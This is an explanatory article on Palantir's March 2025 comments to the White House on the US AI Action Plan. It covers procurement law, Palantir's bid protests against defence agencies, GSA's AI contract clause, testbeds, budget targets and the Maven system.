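# Palantir's comments on the 2025 US AI Action Plan

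## The White House request and Palantir's reply

The White House published its artificial intelligence (AI) strategy, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on July 23, 2025. Before drafting it, officials asked the public what it should contain. Palantir (2025), a US company that sells data and AI software to governments and businesses, submitted one of the 10,068 responses on the government's website. In a 13-page letter dated March 15, 2025, Palantir advised the government to buy more commercial software, approve it faster, use AI in every agency and keep advanced chips from China.

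The plan covers several of the same subjects as Palantir's comments. That alone does not show that Palantir influenced it, since thousands of others also wrote to the White House, and the administration had announced its aims before anyone replied. The significance of the overlap depends partly on what the government had asked for and what officials were required to do with the responses.

### Palantir's business

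Palantir started in 2003 by building software for US intelligence agencies to use in counterterrorism, and later took on commercial customers. Its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US securities regulator, lists four main products. Gotham combines data from many sensors and sources so that military and intelligence staff can follow a situation and plan operations. Foundry is a more general system for combining an organisation's data and running daily work from it. All of Palantir's commercial customers use Foundry, as do many government ones. Apollo installs and updates software almost anywhere the customer wants to run it, including on the customer's own machines. The newest product, the Artificial Intelligence Platform, dates from 2023 and connects a customer's data to large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots.

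The Information reported that Palantir does not develop those models itself and earns its money from software that works on top of other companies' AI. This largely explains why the letter is mostly about how the government buys and uses AI, with very little about building it.

The US government accounted for $1.9 billion of Palantir's $4.5 billion revenue in 2025 and $1.2 billion of its $2.9 billion revenue in 2024, the last full year before the letter. That was a little over 40 percent in both years. US and foreign governments together accounted for 54 percent of revenue in 2025. US government revenue has since grown faster. *Palantir’s revenue rises 96% to $2.3 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports $953 million for the third quarter of 2026, up from $486 million a year earlier and about half the total for all of 2025. *Palantir’s US commercial revenue tops government for the first time* (Dina,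 2026) cites the same figure from the company's earnings release and notes that sales to US businesses had just overtaken it, at $984 million.

Palantir's customers generally sign up for one to five years and pay for access to existing software, which Palantir's staff help configure. In its annual report, Palantir identifies its fundamental competition as potential customers' attempts to build their own systems, often with outside consultants and IT contractors. The Federal Acquisition Streamlining Act of 1994 (FASA) steers agencies away from this alternative through its commercial preference, which requires them to buy existing commercial products, adapted if need be, wherever practicable, before paying for custom development. Palantir tells investors that it intends to capture a larger share of federal software spending, and it lists FASA's effect among the factors on which its market share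 expectations depend.

Government-wide rules also matter to Palantir because a change that applies to every agency would reach many separate buyers at once. Palantir counts the Food and Drug Administration, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health as three customers, although all belong to one department, because each has its own procurement process. Palantir's advice may still be right, but the company stood to gain from much of what it recommended, so its claims about waste and delay need independent support.

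### What the government asked, and what it owed in return

On January 23, 2025, three days after returning to office, President Trump signed Executive Order 14179, "Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence". It gave a group of presidential advisers 180 days to produce an action plan. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which led the drafting, published a request for information on February 6, working through the coordination office of a federal research programme called Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) and with the National Science Foundation. The comment period closed on March 15. (A later White House announcement speaks of seven weeks, but the dates give a little over five.)

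According to NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, the official page for the responses, OSTP asked which priority actions would "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and how to keep unnecessarily burdensome requirements from holding back private innovation. OSTP had already set the goal and was asking the public how to reach it, so a respondent who favoured American leadership was agreeing with the premise of the request.

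OSTP released the comments on April 24. In the White House's *American Public Submits Over 10,000 Comments on White House’s AI Action Plan*, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said the volume reflected Americans' deep interest in the future of AI. The count of 10,068 excludes duplicates and submissions that did not respond to the request. NITRD attached a disclaimer that the responses do not represent the views of the US government, so the appearance of Palantir's letter on an official website does not imply the government's approval.

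A request for information is a public notice inviting anyone to send a government body their views before it decides policy. When a US agency makes binding regulations, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 generally requires it to publish its proposal, take comments and consider them, and courts expect it to answer the significant ones when it issues the final rule. An affected company can sue if it believes the agency ignored a serious objection. OSTP was only requesting information, so it had no duty to reply to Palantir or anyone else, say which recommendations it took up, or explain why it passed over the rest. According to The Hill, the White House said the feedback would influence its policy, but this was an unenforceable statement of intent. Officials had 130 days between the close of comments and the publication of the plan, so reading every response would have meant reading about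 77 a day.

A notice at the top of Palantir's letter permits the government to reuse its contents in the plan without attribution. This makes the letter's influence even harder to trace, because officials could have copied whole sentences without crediting the company.

The plan appeared on July 23, one day after the 180 days ran out. Its 28 pages contain more than 90 recommended policy actions under three pillars: faster innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The plan sets out steps for agencies to consider. *President Trump's AI Action Plan* (2025), a Latham & Watkins briefing for the law firm's clients, notes that it is not formally binding and does not require agencies or companies to take specific actions.

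The three executive orders that Trump signed alongside the plan are different, because they do bind federal agencies:

- "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government" tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, which the order calls truth-seeking and ideological neutrality.
- "Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure" speeds up approvals for large data centres and opens federal land and financial support to them.
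- "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack" gives the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a programme that backs the sale abroad of complete packages of American chips, models and applications.

Only the order on "woke AI" is about federal purchasing, and it concerns the content that language models produce. Palantir's main subjects, how the government buys software and how quickly, are covered only in the advisory document.

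The plan is advisory, but most agency heads answer to the president, and a recommended action may turn into an internal memo, a contract clause or a budget request. Palantir's advice could change anything only if officials put it into the plan and an agency then acted on it. Some of the proposals also need Congress, because only Congress can amend a statute or provide new money.

### The letter

Palantir addressed the letter to NITRD's coordination office and dated it on the last day of the comment period. After a short introduction, it sets out fourteen recommendations under five headings:

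1. **Modernize federal AI acquisition and deployment.** (a) Strengthen FASA. (b) Speed up the authority to operate (ATO), the formal security approval that a system needs before a federal agency may run it. (c) Make more use of other transactions (OTs), federal agreements made outside most ordinary procurement rules.
2. **Invest in foundational data infrastructure.** (a) Build up the testing and evaluation of AI. (b) Give priority to privacy, security and data governance.
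3. **Establish initiatives and incentives for AI adoption.** (a) Create testbeds, controlled environments in which developers try AI systems on realistic agency data. (b) Spend at least 1% of every agency's budget on AI.
4. **Pursue existing opportunities in government.** (a) Fund AI in military command and control systems. (b) Invest in healthcare data. (c) Improve fraud detection. (d) Have every agency complete a flagship AI project within nine months.
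5. **Maintain American global leadership.** (a) Host the next global AI summit in Silicon Valley in 2025. (b) Keep cutting-edge AI chips from adversaries. (c) Develop AI with allies in ways that affirm American values.

Palantir starts from the premise that the United States has significant advantages in AI but faces growing pressure from rival states, above all China under the Chinese Communist Party. It places much of the problem at home, arguing that the country has the best technology industry in the world but that the government fails to use it because of "policy and habit", in particular slow procurement and certification. By linking this administrative complaint to competition with China, Palantir makes it a matter of national security. It does not say how far slow procurement has set the United States back against China. It concludes that the cost of inaction "far exceeds the investments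 required", but does not estimate what its proposals would cost.

In its introduction, Palantir writes that its recommendations will promote "human flourishing, economic competitiveness, and national security". It was repeating a phrase from Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed seven weeks before the date on the letter. The same phrase appears in the White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, the official web summary of the plan, but this shared wording doesn't show that the White House borrowed from Palantir.

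Palantir says that AI touches many areas of policy, "from energy consumption to workforce implications", and that it chose to concentrate on software and applications. It mostly keeps to this focus. The main exception is the recommendation on chips, and even there Palantir proposes new software to detect smuggling.

Palantir's letter has large omissions. Apart from that remark about consumption, it mentions energy only in a list of industries that use Palantir's products. It mentions intellectual property only in connection with government contracts and testbeds, and never discusses copyright or the dispute over training AI on protected books, images and articles. It also doesn't address state AI laws or catastrophic risk from advanced models, such as a very capable system helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping human control. Palantir does recommend testing, but the stated purpose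 is to confirm that a system performs well enough for an agency to use it.

Because of these gaps, Palantir's letter is unlikely to have influenced several parts of the plan. The plan devotes one of its pillars to infrastructure, including the power grid, and recommends that agencies that distribute AI funding consider how heavily a state regulates AI. It also has separate headings for biosecurity and for the national security risks of the most advanced models.

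Palantir's business probably explains some of what the letter leaves out. The Information put the company's capital expenditure at $22 million for the first half of 2026, a tiny sum next to the cost of building data centres. Palantir rents its computing, and at the end of 2025 it had $1.76 billion in purchase commitments, mainly for cloud hosting. Power supply and training data are more pressing problems for companies that run data centres and build models. State laws are less clear-cut, because they can also apply to businesses that deploy AI, and Palantir's forecasts to investors cover AI regulation. The company may well have views that it left out of this letter.

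OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, did address state laws. The Hill reported that OpenAI asked in its 15-page submission for relief from the hundreds of AI bills in state legislatures, in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government, and that, like Palantir, it wanted export controls aimed at China. In *Palantir Urges U.S. to Prioritize National Security and AI Adoption*, McKay considers Palantir distinctive for its stress on military uses and procurement reform, but notes that Google also wanted more AI in government and complained of bureaucratic delay.

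## Buying commercial software and approving it faster

Palantir's first three recommendations, on FASA, the ATO and OTs, all concern procurement.

### How the three proposals would work

In *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2018), a case that Palantir brought, the Federal Circuit appeals court set out the duties that FASA's commercial preference places on agencies. An agency must describe what it needs by function or performance, so that existing products have a chance to qualify. Except for small purchases, it must research the market before inviting bids. It must then determine whether a commercial product meets the need, could meet it after modification, or could meet it if the agency changed its own requirements "to a reasonable extent". The preference applies "to the maximum extent practicable", so an agency can still buy custom software when no commercial product is suitable.

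Palantir proposes a stricter test, under which agencies would choose custom development only in "rare and justifiable circumstances". It also wants the government to review every proposed and ongoing project for compliance with FASA. Projects that fail, especially those at an early stage, might have to go through a new competition. A general review would make the government responsible for enforcement, which now depends largely on vendors being willing to protest particular purchases.

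The second proposal aims to speed up the authorization to operate (ATO). Before an agency switches on a new system, its staff document how the system works and test it against a list of security controls. A senior official then decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk. A company that sells to ten agencies may go through this ten times. Palantir asks for clear guidelines on assessing AI systems, automated security tests, and scrutiny in proportion to risk, so that a tool for summarising public documents would face fewer checks than one that handles intelligence. It also wants reciprocity, meaning that agencies would accept each other's approvals.

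Palantir gives no figures for how long approvals take or how much of the delay is avoidable. It says its changes would not compromise security, but reciprocity has limits. Each agency approves a system for its own data, users and network connections, so a second agency can reuse the test results but must still judge the risk in its own setting. Reciprocity would help Palantir, whose software already runs in many agencies, as well as smaller rivals that are less able to afford repeated approvals.

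The third proposal is to use more OTs. Congress allows certain agencies, above all the Department of Defense, to sign these agreements, often to pay for a prototype that may lead to a production deal. The two sides can negotiate terms that rules fix in ordinary contracts, such as accounting and rights in the software. Palantir complains that agencies are turning OTs back into ordinary contracts. It suggests requiring firm fixed prices, which make the seller bear any cost overrun, and standard commercial intellectual property terms, which generally let the seller keep its code and license it to the agency. These requirements would protect commercial vendors but remove some of the freedom to negotiate that makes OTs attractive.

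### The lawsuit against the Army

The letter does not mention that Palantir had already sued the government over FASA and won. The case was about the Distributed Common Ground System-Army, the Army's main system for processing battlefield intelligence. The first version was close to obsolete, and in 2014 the Army began planning a second. It commissioned a market study from MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, which recommended starting with two commercial components, a cloud service and a ready-made data platform, and adding other applications. In July 2015 a separate Army analysis also favoured combining commercial software with custom tools. But that same month, the Army's market research report concluded that the system could not be bought as a commercial product. The Federal Circuit noted that the report gave no analysis to support its statement that "significant portions" of the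 work were unavailable commercially.

In December 2015 the Army invited bids to develop the system under a contract that would reimburse the developer's costs. Palantir wanted to sell the Army its Gotham platform instead, so it protested to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), a congressional agency that hears disputes over federal contracts. GAO ruled that the Army had discretion to choose its acquisition strategy, according to Washington Technology's *Palantir challenges DIA's sole-source contract plan* (2025). Palantir then took the case to the Court of Federal Claims. One day after Palantir filed, the government formally determined that no commercial item would meet the need.

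Palantir won *Palantir USG, Inc. v. United States* (2016) in the Court of Federal Claims. Judge Marian Blank Horn found that the Army had acted arbitrarily by failing to determine whether commercial products could meet its requirements. She barred the Army from awarding the contract until it had made that determination, but did not order it to buy Gotham.

The government had argued that Palantir could bid like anyone else. Horn called this "somewhat disingenuous", because the Army had asked only for development work and for accounting procedures that companies selling at fixed prices do not normally have. Palantir told the court that it sold only at fixed prices and had no such procedures. Its later request for fixed prices in OTs would therefore make its own pricing practice part of the rules.

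The Federal Circuit upheld the injunction in September 2018. Government lawyers said Horn had added to the statute by writing that the Army should "fully investigate" commercial options. The appeals judges read such phrases as other ways of saying "determine", the word Congress used.

The Army switched to a commercial approach and Palantir won the contract. According to Washington Technology's *Palantir invokes its favorite law again* (2026), this accelerated the company's federal growth. Palantir's prime contracts grew from $262.7 million in 2021, when it entered the publication's ranking of the 100 largest federal contractors, to over $1 billion by 2026.

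### Testing the argument

Palantir argues for enforcing FASA on the grounds that adapting an existing product is cheaper and quicker than building one, that the law already requires agencies to prefer existing products, and that agencies fail to do so out of habit.

The first premise is plausible, but Palantir offers no cost comparison. In 1994, Congress expected that buying proven products could eliminate research and development, shorten lead times and reduce testing. How far that holds depends on the product. In the Army's 2015 analysis of one mapping capability, commercial software had lower cost and schedule risk than the hybrid option, but the hybrid scored highest overall. A fair comparison would also count licence fees over the system's life and the cost of adapting the product, which can grow until the purchase resembles custom development.

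Palantir is mostly right about the law. The courts confirmed that an agency can't skip the determination or design a competition that shuts out commercial sellers without making one. But an agency complies if it does the research and honestly concludes that nothing suitable exists. The Army case was about a missing determination, so it doesn't support the much stronger rule that custom work should be rare.

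Independent sources support the claim that agencies fall short. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2018) wrote that agencies often persist in using noncommercial methods for things readily available on the market. It added that the administrative burden on commercial purchases had multiplied since 1994, which suggests that some of the problem lies in the rules. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The 30-Year-Old Procurement Law Behind the Pentagon’s Marketplace Push* makes a similar point about culture, noting that both Palantir and the rocket company SpaceX had to sue the Department of Defense to get the preference applied. But these are cases that vendors chose to fight, so they don't show how often agencies break the law across thousands of purchases. The review that Palantir proposes could measure this.

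### Objections

Palantir would gain from a properly enforced FASA, but so would anyone else selling a commercial product, including its competitors.

Dependence on one supplier is a more serious worry. If a vendor owns the code, an agency that wants to leave has to move its data, retrain its staff and rebuild whatever it has built on top. However, custom development does not guarantee independence. In 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency wanted to continue a custom analysis project called Prometheus with the same developer. It said it could not hold a competition because it lacked the software rights and documentation to share with other bidders. Who holds those rights, and whether the agency can export its data in a usable form, may matter more than whether the software began as a commercial product. In its letter, Palantir asks for standard commercial terms but does not discuss how an agency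 would switch vendors.

Palantir also receives awards without competition, the kind it objected to in the Prometheus case. HigherGov's *19AQMM25A1228-19AQMM25F7364*, an entry in a database of government contracts, records a State Department order worth up to $48.6 million over five years, with a single bid. That is not surprising, because the order came under an existing purchasing agreement for Palantir products. HigherGov's *W519TC25D0039-W9128Z25FA010* records an order of Palantir licences under the company's Army-wide agreement and lists the justification that only one company could supply the product.

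A single-source award is harder to explain when other companies say they can do the work. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement received over fifty responses during market research for an investigative case management system, then planned to award the contract to Palantir without competition. OrangeSlices' *Challengers Protest of DHS plans to sole source Investigative Case Management (ICM)* reports that a rival, Kaseware, protested and that GAO dismissed the case in July 2025. The dismissal does not establish that the agency was right. But FASA can lead an agency to consider a commercial product without creating much competition between commercial products.

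OTs raise a similar concern because they are exempt from many of the rules that let outsiders check a purchase. Inside Unmanned Systems cites GAO figures showing that the Department of Defense's OT spending on prototypes and production rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to more than $18 billion in fiscal 2024. GAO also found that the department does not systematically track how many prototypes lead to follow-on production contracts, so nobody can say whether this faster route gets more working equipment to the forces.

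Palantir's work for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency shows how an OT can lead to a lasting position. The company developed GARNET, a platform on which analysts build data tools, through an OT with the Army Research Lab. The agency then chose Palantir for the production version without a competition, and the defence company BAE Systems protested. Washington Technology's *New defense law helps NGA fend off contract protest* (2025) reports that the agency took corrective action by giving Palantir the same contract under a new legal justification. This can be justified because a new competition after a successful prototype takes time and may discard working software, but it means there has to be real competition at the prototype stage.

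### The MARS dispute

In 2026 Palantir used its FASA argument against a much larger DIA project, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). DIA had been developing MARS for eight years to replace a Cold War-era military intelligence system. In a protest obtained by Axios' *Scoop*, Palantir accused DIA of wasting money by trying to build MARS from scratch, with unreliable results, while refusing to consider a commercial solution. A DIA spokesperson replied that MARS "used predominantly commercial off the shelf software" within a modular, open design.

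Both descriptions could be partly true. An agency can buy databases, cloud services and analysis tools, then pay a contractor to write the software that joins them. Most of the components would be commercial, but the central platform would be custom. The Army's system also contained many commercial products, but Palantir complained in 2016 that the Army wanted to develop the central data platform itself. Settling the MARS dispute would require knowing which parts DIA had bought, which it had paid to develop, and whether its market research had considered replacing the custom parts.

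HigherGov's *MARS ADOS* (2026), a contract forecast published before the protest, describes a General Services Administration (GSA) contract worth between $1 billion and $2 billion to maintain, improve and modernise MARS, with bidding expected to open in March 2026. GSA often runs purchases for other agencies. The forecast is mainly for engineering and IT services, which suggests a good deal of custom work, though any large system needs engineers, even one made from commercial parts. Replacing MARS after eight years would also carry switching costs. In its letter, Palantir had emphasised recompeting projects still at an early stage.

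GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc. (47QFCA26R0023)* (2026), the page for protest B-424519.1, is probably the record of the MARS protest, though it does not name MARS. The connection rests on the date, May 2026, and the agency, GSA's Federal Acquisition Service, which matches the forecast. GAO dismissed the protest on June 3, according to OrangeSlices' *Protest Dismissed*, and also lists a companion protest, B-424519.2, as dismissed. GAO published no reason for either dismissal. OrangeSlices cautions that a dismissal often follows concessions by the agency, so the outcome could be a defeat for Palantir or a partial success. GAO did not rule on whether DIA had broken the law.

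Two other Palantir protests against DIA are easy to confuse with this one. Inside Unmanned Systems links docket B-424519.1 to ASTRA, a separate analysis platform. But Palantir filed its ASTRA protest on July 20, 2026, almost seven weeks after GAO closed that docket. GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2026), a dismissed protest that lists DIA itself as the agency, fits ASTRA better. The dockets in GAO's *Palantir USG, Inc* (2025) and a companion GAO page from 2025 appear to belong to Prometheus.

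| Project | Palantir's objection | Likely GAO docket | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, 2025 | Custom development without competition | B-423684.1 and B-423684.3 | Dismissed after DIA took corrective action |
| MARS, 2026 | DIA would not consider a commercial solution | B-424519.1 and B-424519.2 | Dismissed, no reason published |
| ASTRA, 2026 | Request for custom development | B-424666.1 | DIA withdrew the request for bids on July 24; protest dismissed |

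An unnamed senior Trump national security official told Axios that it would not be surprising if officials acted swiftly to let any company compete for MARS, and that they might even cancel and redesign the programme. Protests can stop a purchase without leading to a replacement. Washington Technology reported in July 2026 that DIA appeared not to have issued a replacement for the Prometheus purchase, a year after Palantir challenged it. A government-wide review of projects could cause similar delays on a larger scale, although continuing to pay for unsuitable software would have costs too.

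### Procurement changes since the letter

The Defense Department had already begun some of what Palantir wanted. On March 6, 2025, nine days before the date of Palantir's letter, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the software memo that the letter cites. The memo made commercial solutions openings (CSOs) the default way to seek software under the department's software acquisition process, and OTs the default form of award. CSOs are simplified competitions in which an agency states a problem and firms offer commercial products. Palantir asked other agencies to consider similar guidance and wanted procurement staff trained to use these methods.

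President Trump signed two relevant executive orders the following month. "Modernizing Defense Acquisitions and Spurring Innovation in the Defense Industrial Base", of April 9, called for a first preference for commercial solutions and a general preference for OTs in defence purchasing. "Ensuring Commercial, Cost-Effective Solutions in Federal Contracts", of April 16, covered the whole government. It required agencies to check that their open requests for non-commercial products complied with FASA and to have a senior official approve such purchases in future. Palantir had proposed a similar review a month earlier, but also wanted it to cover projects already in progress. The complaint behind its proposal was already familiar, as Arnold & Porter's 2018 article shows.

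Palantir also praised the FoRGED Act, Senator Roger Wicker's bill to make commercial products the default for everything the Department of Defense buys. Congress included many of the bill's provisions in the annual defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, but did not pass the bill as a separate law. The administration has been rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rulebook for government purchasing, and Washington Technology reports that the new text also emphasises the preference for commercial products.

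Palantir won $27 million through CSOs in fiscal 2025, or 40 percent of the Department of Defense's unclassified spending through them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Taps Palantir for Accelerated Commercial Procurement* (2026). That implies a total of only about $68 million. A single award, for a project called Hydrant, accounted for $19.6 million of Palantir's total. The $27 million is less than 2 percent of the company's US government revenue for 2025, so the 40 percent share is weak evidence of its overall position in defence procurement.

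### The dispute over GSA's AI clause

In August 2026 Palantir used FASA to challenge the Trump administration's own AI policy. GSA, which runs contracts that many agencies use to buy technology, had drafted a clause for purchases of large language models. The clause was meant to protect government data and apply the "unbiased AI principles" required by Trump's order on "woke AI". Palantir demanded that GSA withdraw it. Washington Technology's *Palantir calls on GSA to withdraw draft AI acquisition rule* reports that the company argued that GSA had no authority to issue the rule and that the rule would break FASA by imposing terms beyond standard commercial practice. Palantir also objected to the clause's treatment of intellectual property and warned that agencies would buy its AI products through other contracts.

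The FASA argument has some basis. In its 2016 decision on the Army case, GAO explained that the regulations implementing FASA let agencies use terms closer to those of the commercial market. But Palantir's court victory was about market research and does not settle which data protections the government may demand from a commercial seller. Palantir also had a practical reason to object, because it builds on other companies' models and could have become responsible for how those suppliers met the government's conditions.

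Most trade groups wanted GSA to revise the clause, not abandon it. They asked for clearer definitions and changes to the flowdown requirements, the duties a main contractor must pass on to its subcontractors. The Information Technology Industry Council wanted the unbiased AI requirement removed, while the Professional Services Council asked GSA to publish the tests it would use to judge compliance. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) lists Palantir, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia among the companies with major objections.

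GSA kept the clause but narrowed it. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version does not generally cover AI that contractors use only internally, and that contractors must pass its requirements down only to subcontractors that handle government data. GSA removed most of the language on unbiased AI principles, though the government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Palantir did not respond when Will asked for its reaction for *‘Hallelujah’* (2026).

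One provision of GSA's AI contract clause still conflicts directly with Palantir's preference for standard commercial terms. The law firm Wiley Rein notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause overrides any conflicting terms of service or other commercial agreement. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026 as a class deviation, a change to GSA's purchasing rules that applies before formal rulemaking. GSA planned to add it to its main government-wide supply contracts on November 6. The formal rulemaking is still to come and will include another round of public comment.

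## Getting agencies to use AI, and keeping chips from China

To use AI, agencies would need not only faster purchasing but also money, suitable data and staff who can tell whether a system works. Palantir's next eight recommendations address these needs. The last three concern America's position abroad, above all China's access to advanced chips. The strategy therefore aims to speed up American use of AI and slow China's.

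### Testing teams and data safeguards

Palantir wants small government teams to test AI systems before release and keep checking them in use. For example, if the Department of Veterans Affairs bought a model to sort benefit claims, the seller might have measured its accuracy on another customer's typed forms, while the department receives thousands of handwritten ones. A testing team would run the model on the department's own forms, count the mistakes and repeat the test whenever the forms changed, so the department would depend less on the seller's claims.

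Palantir also complains that projects stall because agencies lack clear rules on what a system must achieve before staff can use it. It asks for "a minimum bar for implementation", with further improvement on the way to full use. Staff would get useful software sooner, but the model's early mistakes would harm the people whose claims it sorts. Much depends on how high the bar is, and Palantir does not suggest a level or say who should set it.

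The letter then lists four data safeguards. Access controls limit which people and programs can open a record. Deletion mechanisms remove data that an agency no longer has a reason to keep. Minimisation means collecting and keeping only what a task requires. Lineage tracking records where data came from and how it has changed, so that someone who finds an error can trace every model that depends on the faulty data. All four are ordinary good practice, and Palantir sells software that supports them.

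OSTP also asked for comments on AI policy in 2023, under President Biden. Palantir's *Response to the Office of Science and Technology Policy "Request for Information"* shares many ideas with the 2025 letter, including data minimisation, access controls and testing suited to each field of use. It recommends "field-to-learn", which means trying AI early in realistic conditions and finding the problems there. The minimum bar in the 2025 letter is similar to this method.

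The 2025 letter leaves out other parts of the 2023 reply, and doesn't discuss bias, the GDPR (the European Union's data protection law) or outside auditors. In 2023 Palantir recommended checking whether a system's results differ by race, gender or age, and warned that no system can satisfy every mathematical measure of fairness at once. It praised the GDPR and wanted AI systems to allow outside oversight as well as internal audits. It also wrote that promoting innovation should be "contingent on preventing damaging outcomes". The change may reflect OSTP's questions more than Palantir's views, because OSTP asked about rights and equity in 2023 and about American dominance in 2025.

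### A dataset in a testbed

Agencies hold large amounts of data that AI developers could use, but much of it is too sensitive to publish. The testbeds that Palantir proposes would give companies and researchers supervised access to it. One of the letter's examples is catching fraud at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. Palantir does not spell out a procedure, but a set of Medicare claims might go through these steps:

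1. CMS describes the problem, such as finding clinics that bill for treatment they never gave.
2. Staff copy only the fields that developers need, such as the treatment, date, price and clinic, and the patient's age, sex and county. They remove names and Medicare numbers, and give each patient a random code so that repeat visits stay linked.
3. The agency's privacy officer decides whether this is enough to protect patients, and sets standards for who may use the data and for what purpose.
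4. Approved companies build and test their models inside the testbed.
5. CMS compares the results with cases that investigators have already settled and tells the developers where their models went wrong. The developers report errors they find in the data.
6. If CMS wants to use one of the models, it still has to buy it and give it an ATO.

Removing names does not make patients anonymous. In a county of 20,000 people, about two will have a disease that affects one person in 10,000, and age and sex will usually tell them apart. A neighbour who knows about the illness could find the patient's code and read every other treatment the patient received. The privacy officer could have staff replace the county with the state and shift each patient's dates by a random number of days. But shifting the dates would hide a clinic that bills for thirty hours of therapy in one day, so stronger privacy can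 make the data less useful for finding fraud.

Models can also memorise unusual records, so a company might carry personal data out of the testbed inside its model. Palantir would have the privacy officer approve the de-identification. This is a real safeguard, but the officer works for the agency that wants the testbed to succeed. The letter does not mention re-identification or propose penalties for it. It also allows data in "deidentified or minimized form", and minimised data may still identify people.

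### The 1% target

Palantir asks the administration to set a goal that every agency spend at least 1% of its budget on "AI modernization efforts". It argues that agencies will lack direction without dedicated money. It doesn't define AI modernisation or say which budget the 1% applies to, and the choice of budget would greatly change the amount spent.

Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026) gives a rough current base for defence, reporting that the House voted in July 2026 to authorise about $1.15 trillion for national defence. The bill was not yet law, and the total includes some spending outside the Defense Department, such as the Energy Department's work on nuclear weapons. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) spends more than $1.7 trillion a year, mostly on Medicare, Medicaid and other benefits. The part that Congress sets each year,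 which covers medical research, public health and administration, is a little over $100 billion.

| Budget used | Approximate size | 1% for AI |
|---|---|---|
| National defence, House bill for fiscal 2027 | $1.15 trillion | $11.5 billion |
| HHS with benefit payments | over $1.7 trillion | over $17 billion |
| HHS annual appropriations only | a little over $100 billion | a little over $1 billion |

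The smaller HHS figure is the more sensible reading, since the government owes benefit money to patients and their doctors and cannot simply redirect it to software. Meeting the target would still require some departments to spend much more on AI. In its fiscal 2025 budget request, the last before the letter, the Defense Department asked for $1.8 billion for AI out of about $850 billion, or 0.2%. Reaching 1% would have meant spending almost five times as much. The $11.5 billion in the table is about six times Palantir's US government revenue for 2025.

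A fixed percentage would protect AI projects from managers who prefer to keep funding old systems. But it would reward agencies for spending money even without a good use for it, and for relabelling ordinary software as AI. Testing teams could discourage waste if they had the power to stop projects, but Palantir does not propose giving them that power.

### Command systems, health data and fraud

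Palantir calls its next proposals "quick wins". The first is more money for AI in command and control systems, which commanders use to follow events and direct their forces. Palantir cites Project Maven as evidence that this works. The Defense Department started Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Maven led to the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that also combines satellite images, troop records and supply data. The letter does not mention Palantir's role, although the company already had a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*).

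Maven has grown quickly since the letter. *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the department raised the contract's ceiling to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior official who said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September, after the US military operation against Iran began. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a program of record, with a lasting place in the defence budget, by the end of the fiscal year in September. Palantir had asked for this kind of path from experiment to production.

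There is less evidence that Maven works well than that it is popular. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's AI chief, said it helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. That figure measures speed but doesn't show how many of the targets were correct. Stanley also said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). This may save money and reduce confusion, but it would also make Palantir harder to replace.

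Palantir's success story in healthcare is the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), a National Institutes of Health database that gathers patient records from medical centres across the country for research. N3C also runs on Palantir's Foundry software, which the letter again does not mention. Palantir had a direct interest in N3C's funding, and the *Lobbying Report* (2025), a disclosure signed that December, lists support for that funding among the subjects the company's lobbyists raised with Congress. N3C may well deserve the money, but officials reading the letter needed to know that Palantir was describing its own work in both of the examples it named.

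To fight fraud, Palantir wants AI to look for inflated bills and rigged bids in defence contracts, and for drug companies that promote medicines for unapproved uses at the expense of Medicare and Medicaid. It also wants to spread the anti-waste work of GAO and of the Department of Government Efficiency, Trump's cost-cutting office, across agencies, with real-time monitoring. Most payments are honest, so even a fairly accurate model can flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. If a model checks a million claims, 1% of them fraudulent, and catches 95% of the fraud but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claims, it will flag 9,500 fraudulent claims and 49,500 honest ones. Such a model could still help investigators decide where to look, but an agency that automatically stopped every flagged payment would mostly be stopping honest ones.

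Finally, Palantir wants every agency to complete a new flagship AI project, approved by OSTP, within nine months of the plan's publication, which would have been by April 23, 2026. A deadline would force reluctant agencies to choose a project, but nine months is short for an agency that has to find data, buy a system, test it and approve its security. The short deadline would favour existing products, including Palantir's, and projects that are easy to finish over those that matter most. Trump has since put similar pressure on national security agencies. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reports that the president's June 2026 directive also called for deeper partnerships with AI companies.

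### Allies and the summit

Palantir wants the United States to develop AI with allies through existing groups such as NATO, the G7 and the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. It presents this as a contest over values as well as technology, but does not name a joint project. Some allies have since bought Palantir's own software. NATO completed its purchase of a version of Palantir's Maven on March 25, 2025, ten days after the date on the letter. Poland signed a contract for Maven in November 2026, according to *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026). Shared software can help allied forces exchange information, but buying an American product is different from the joint development Palantir described.

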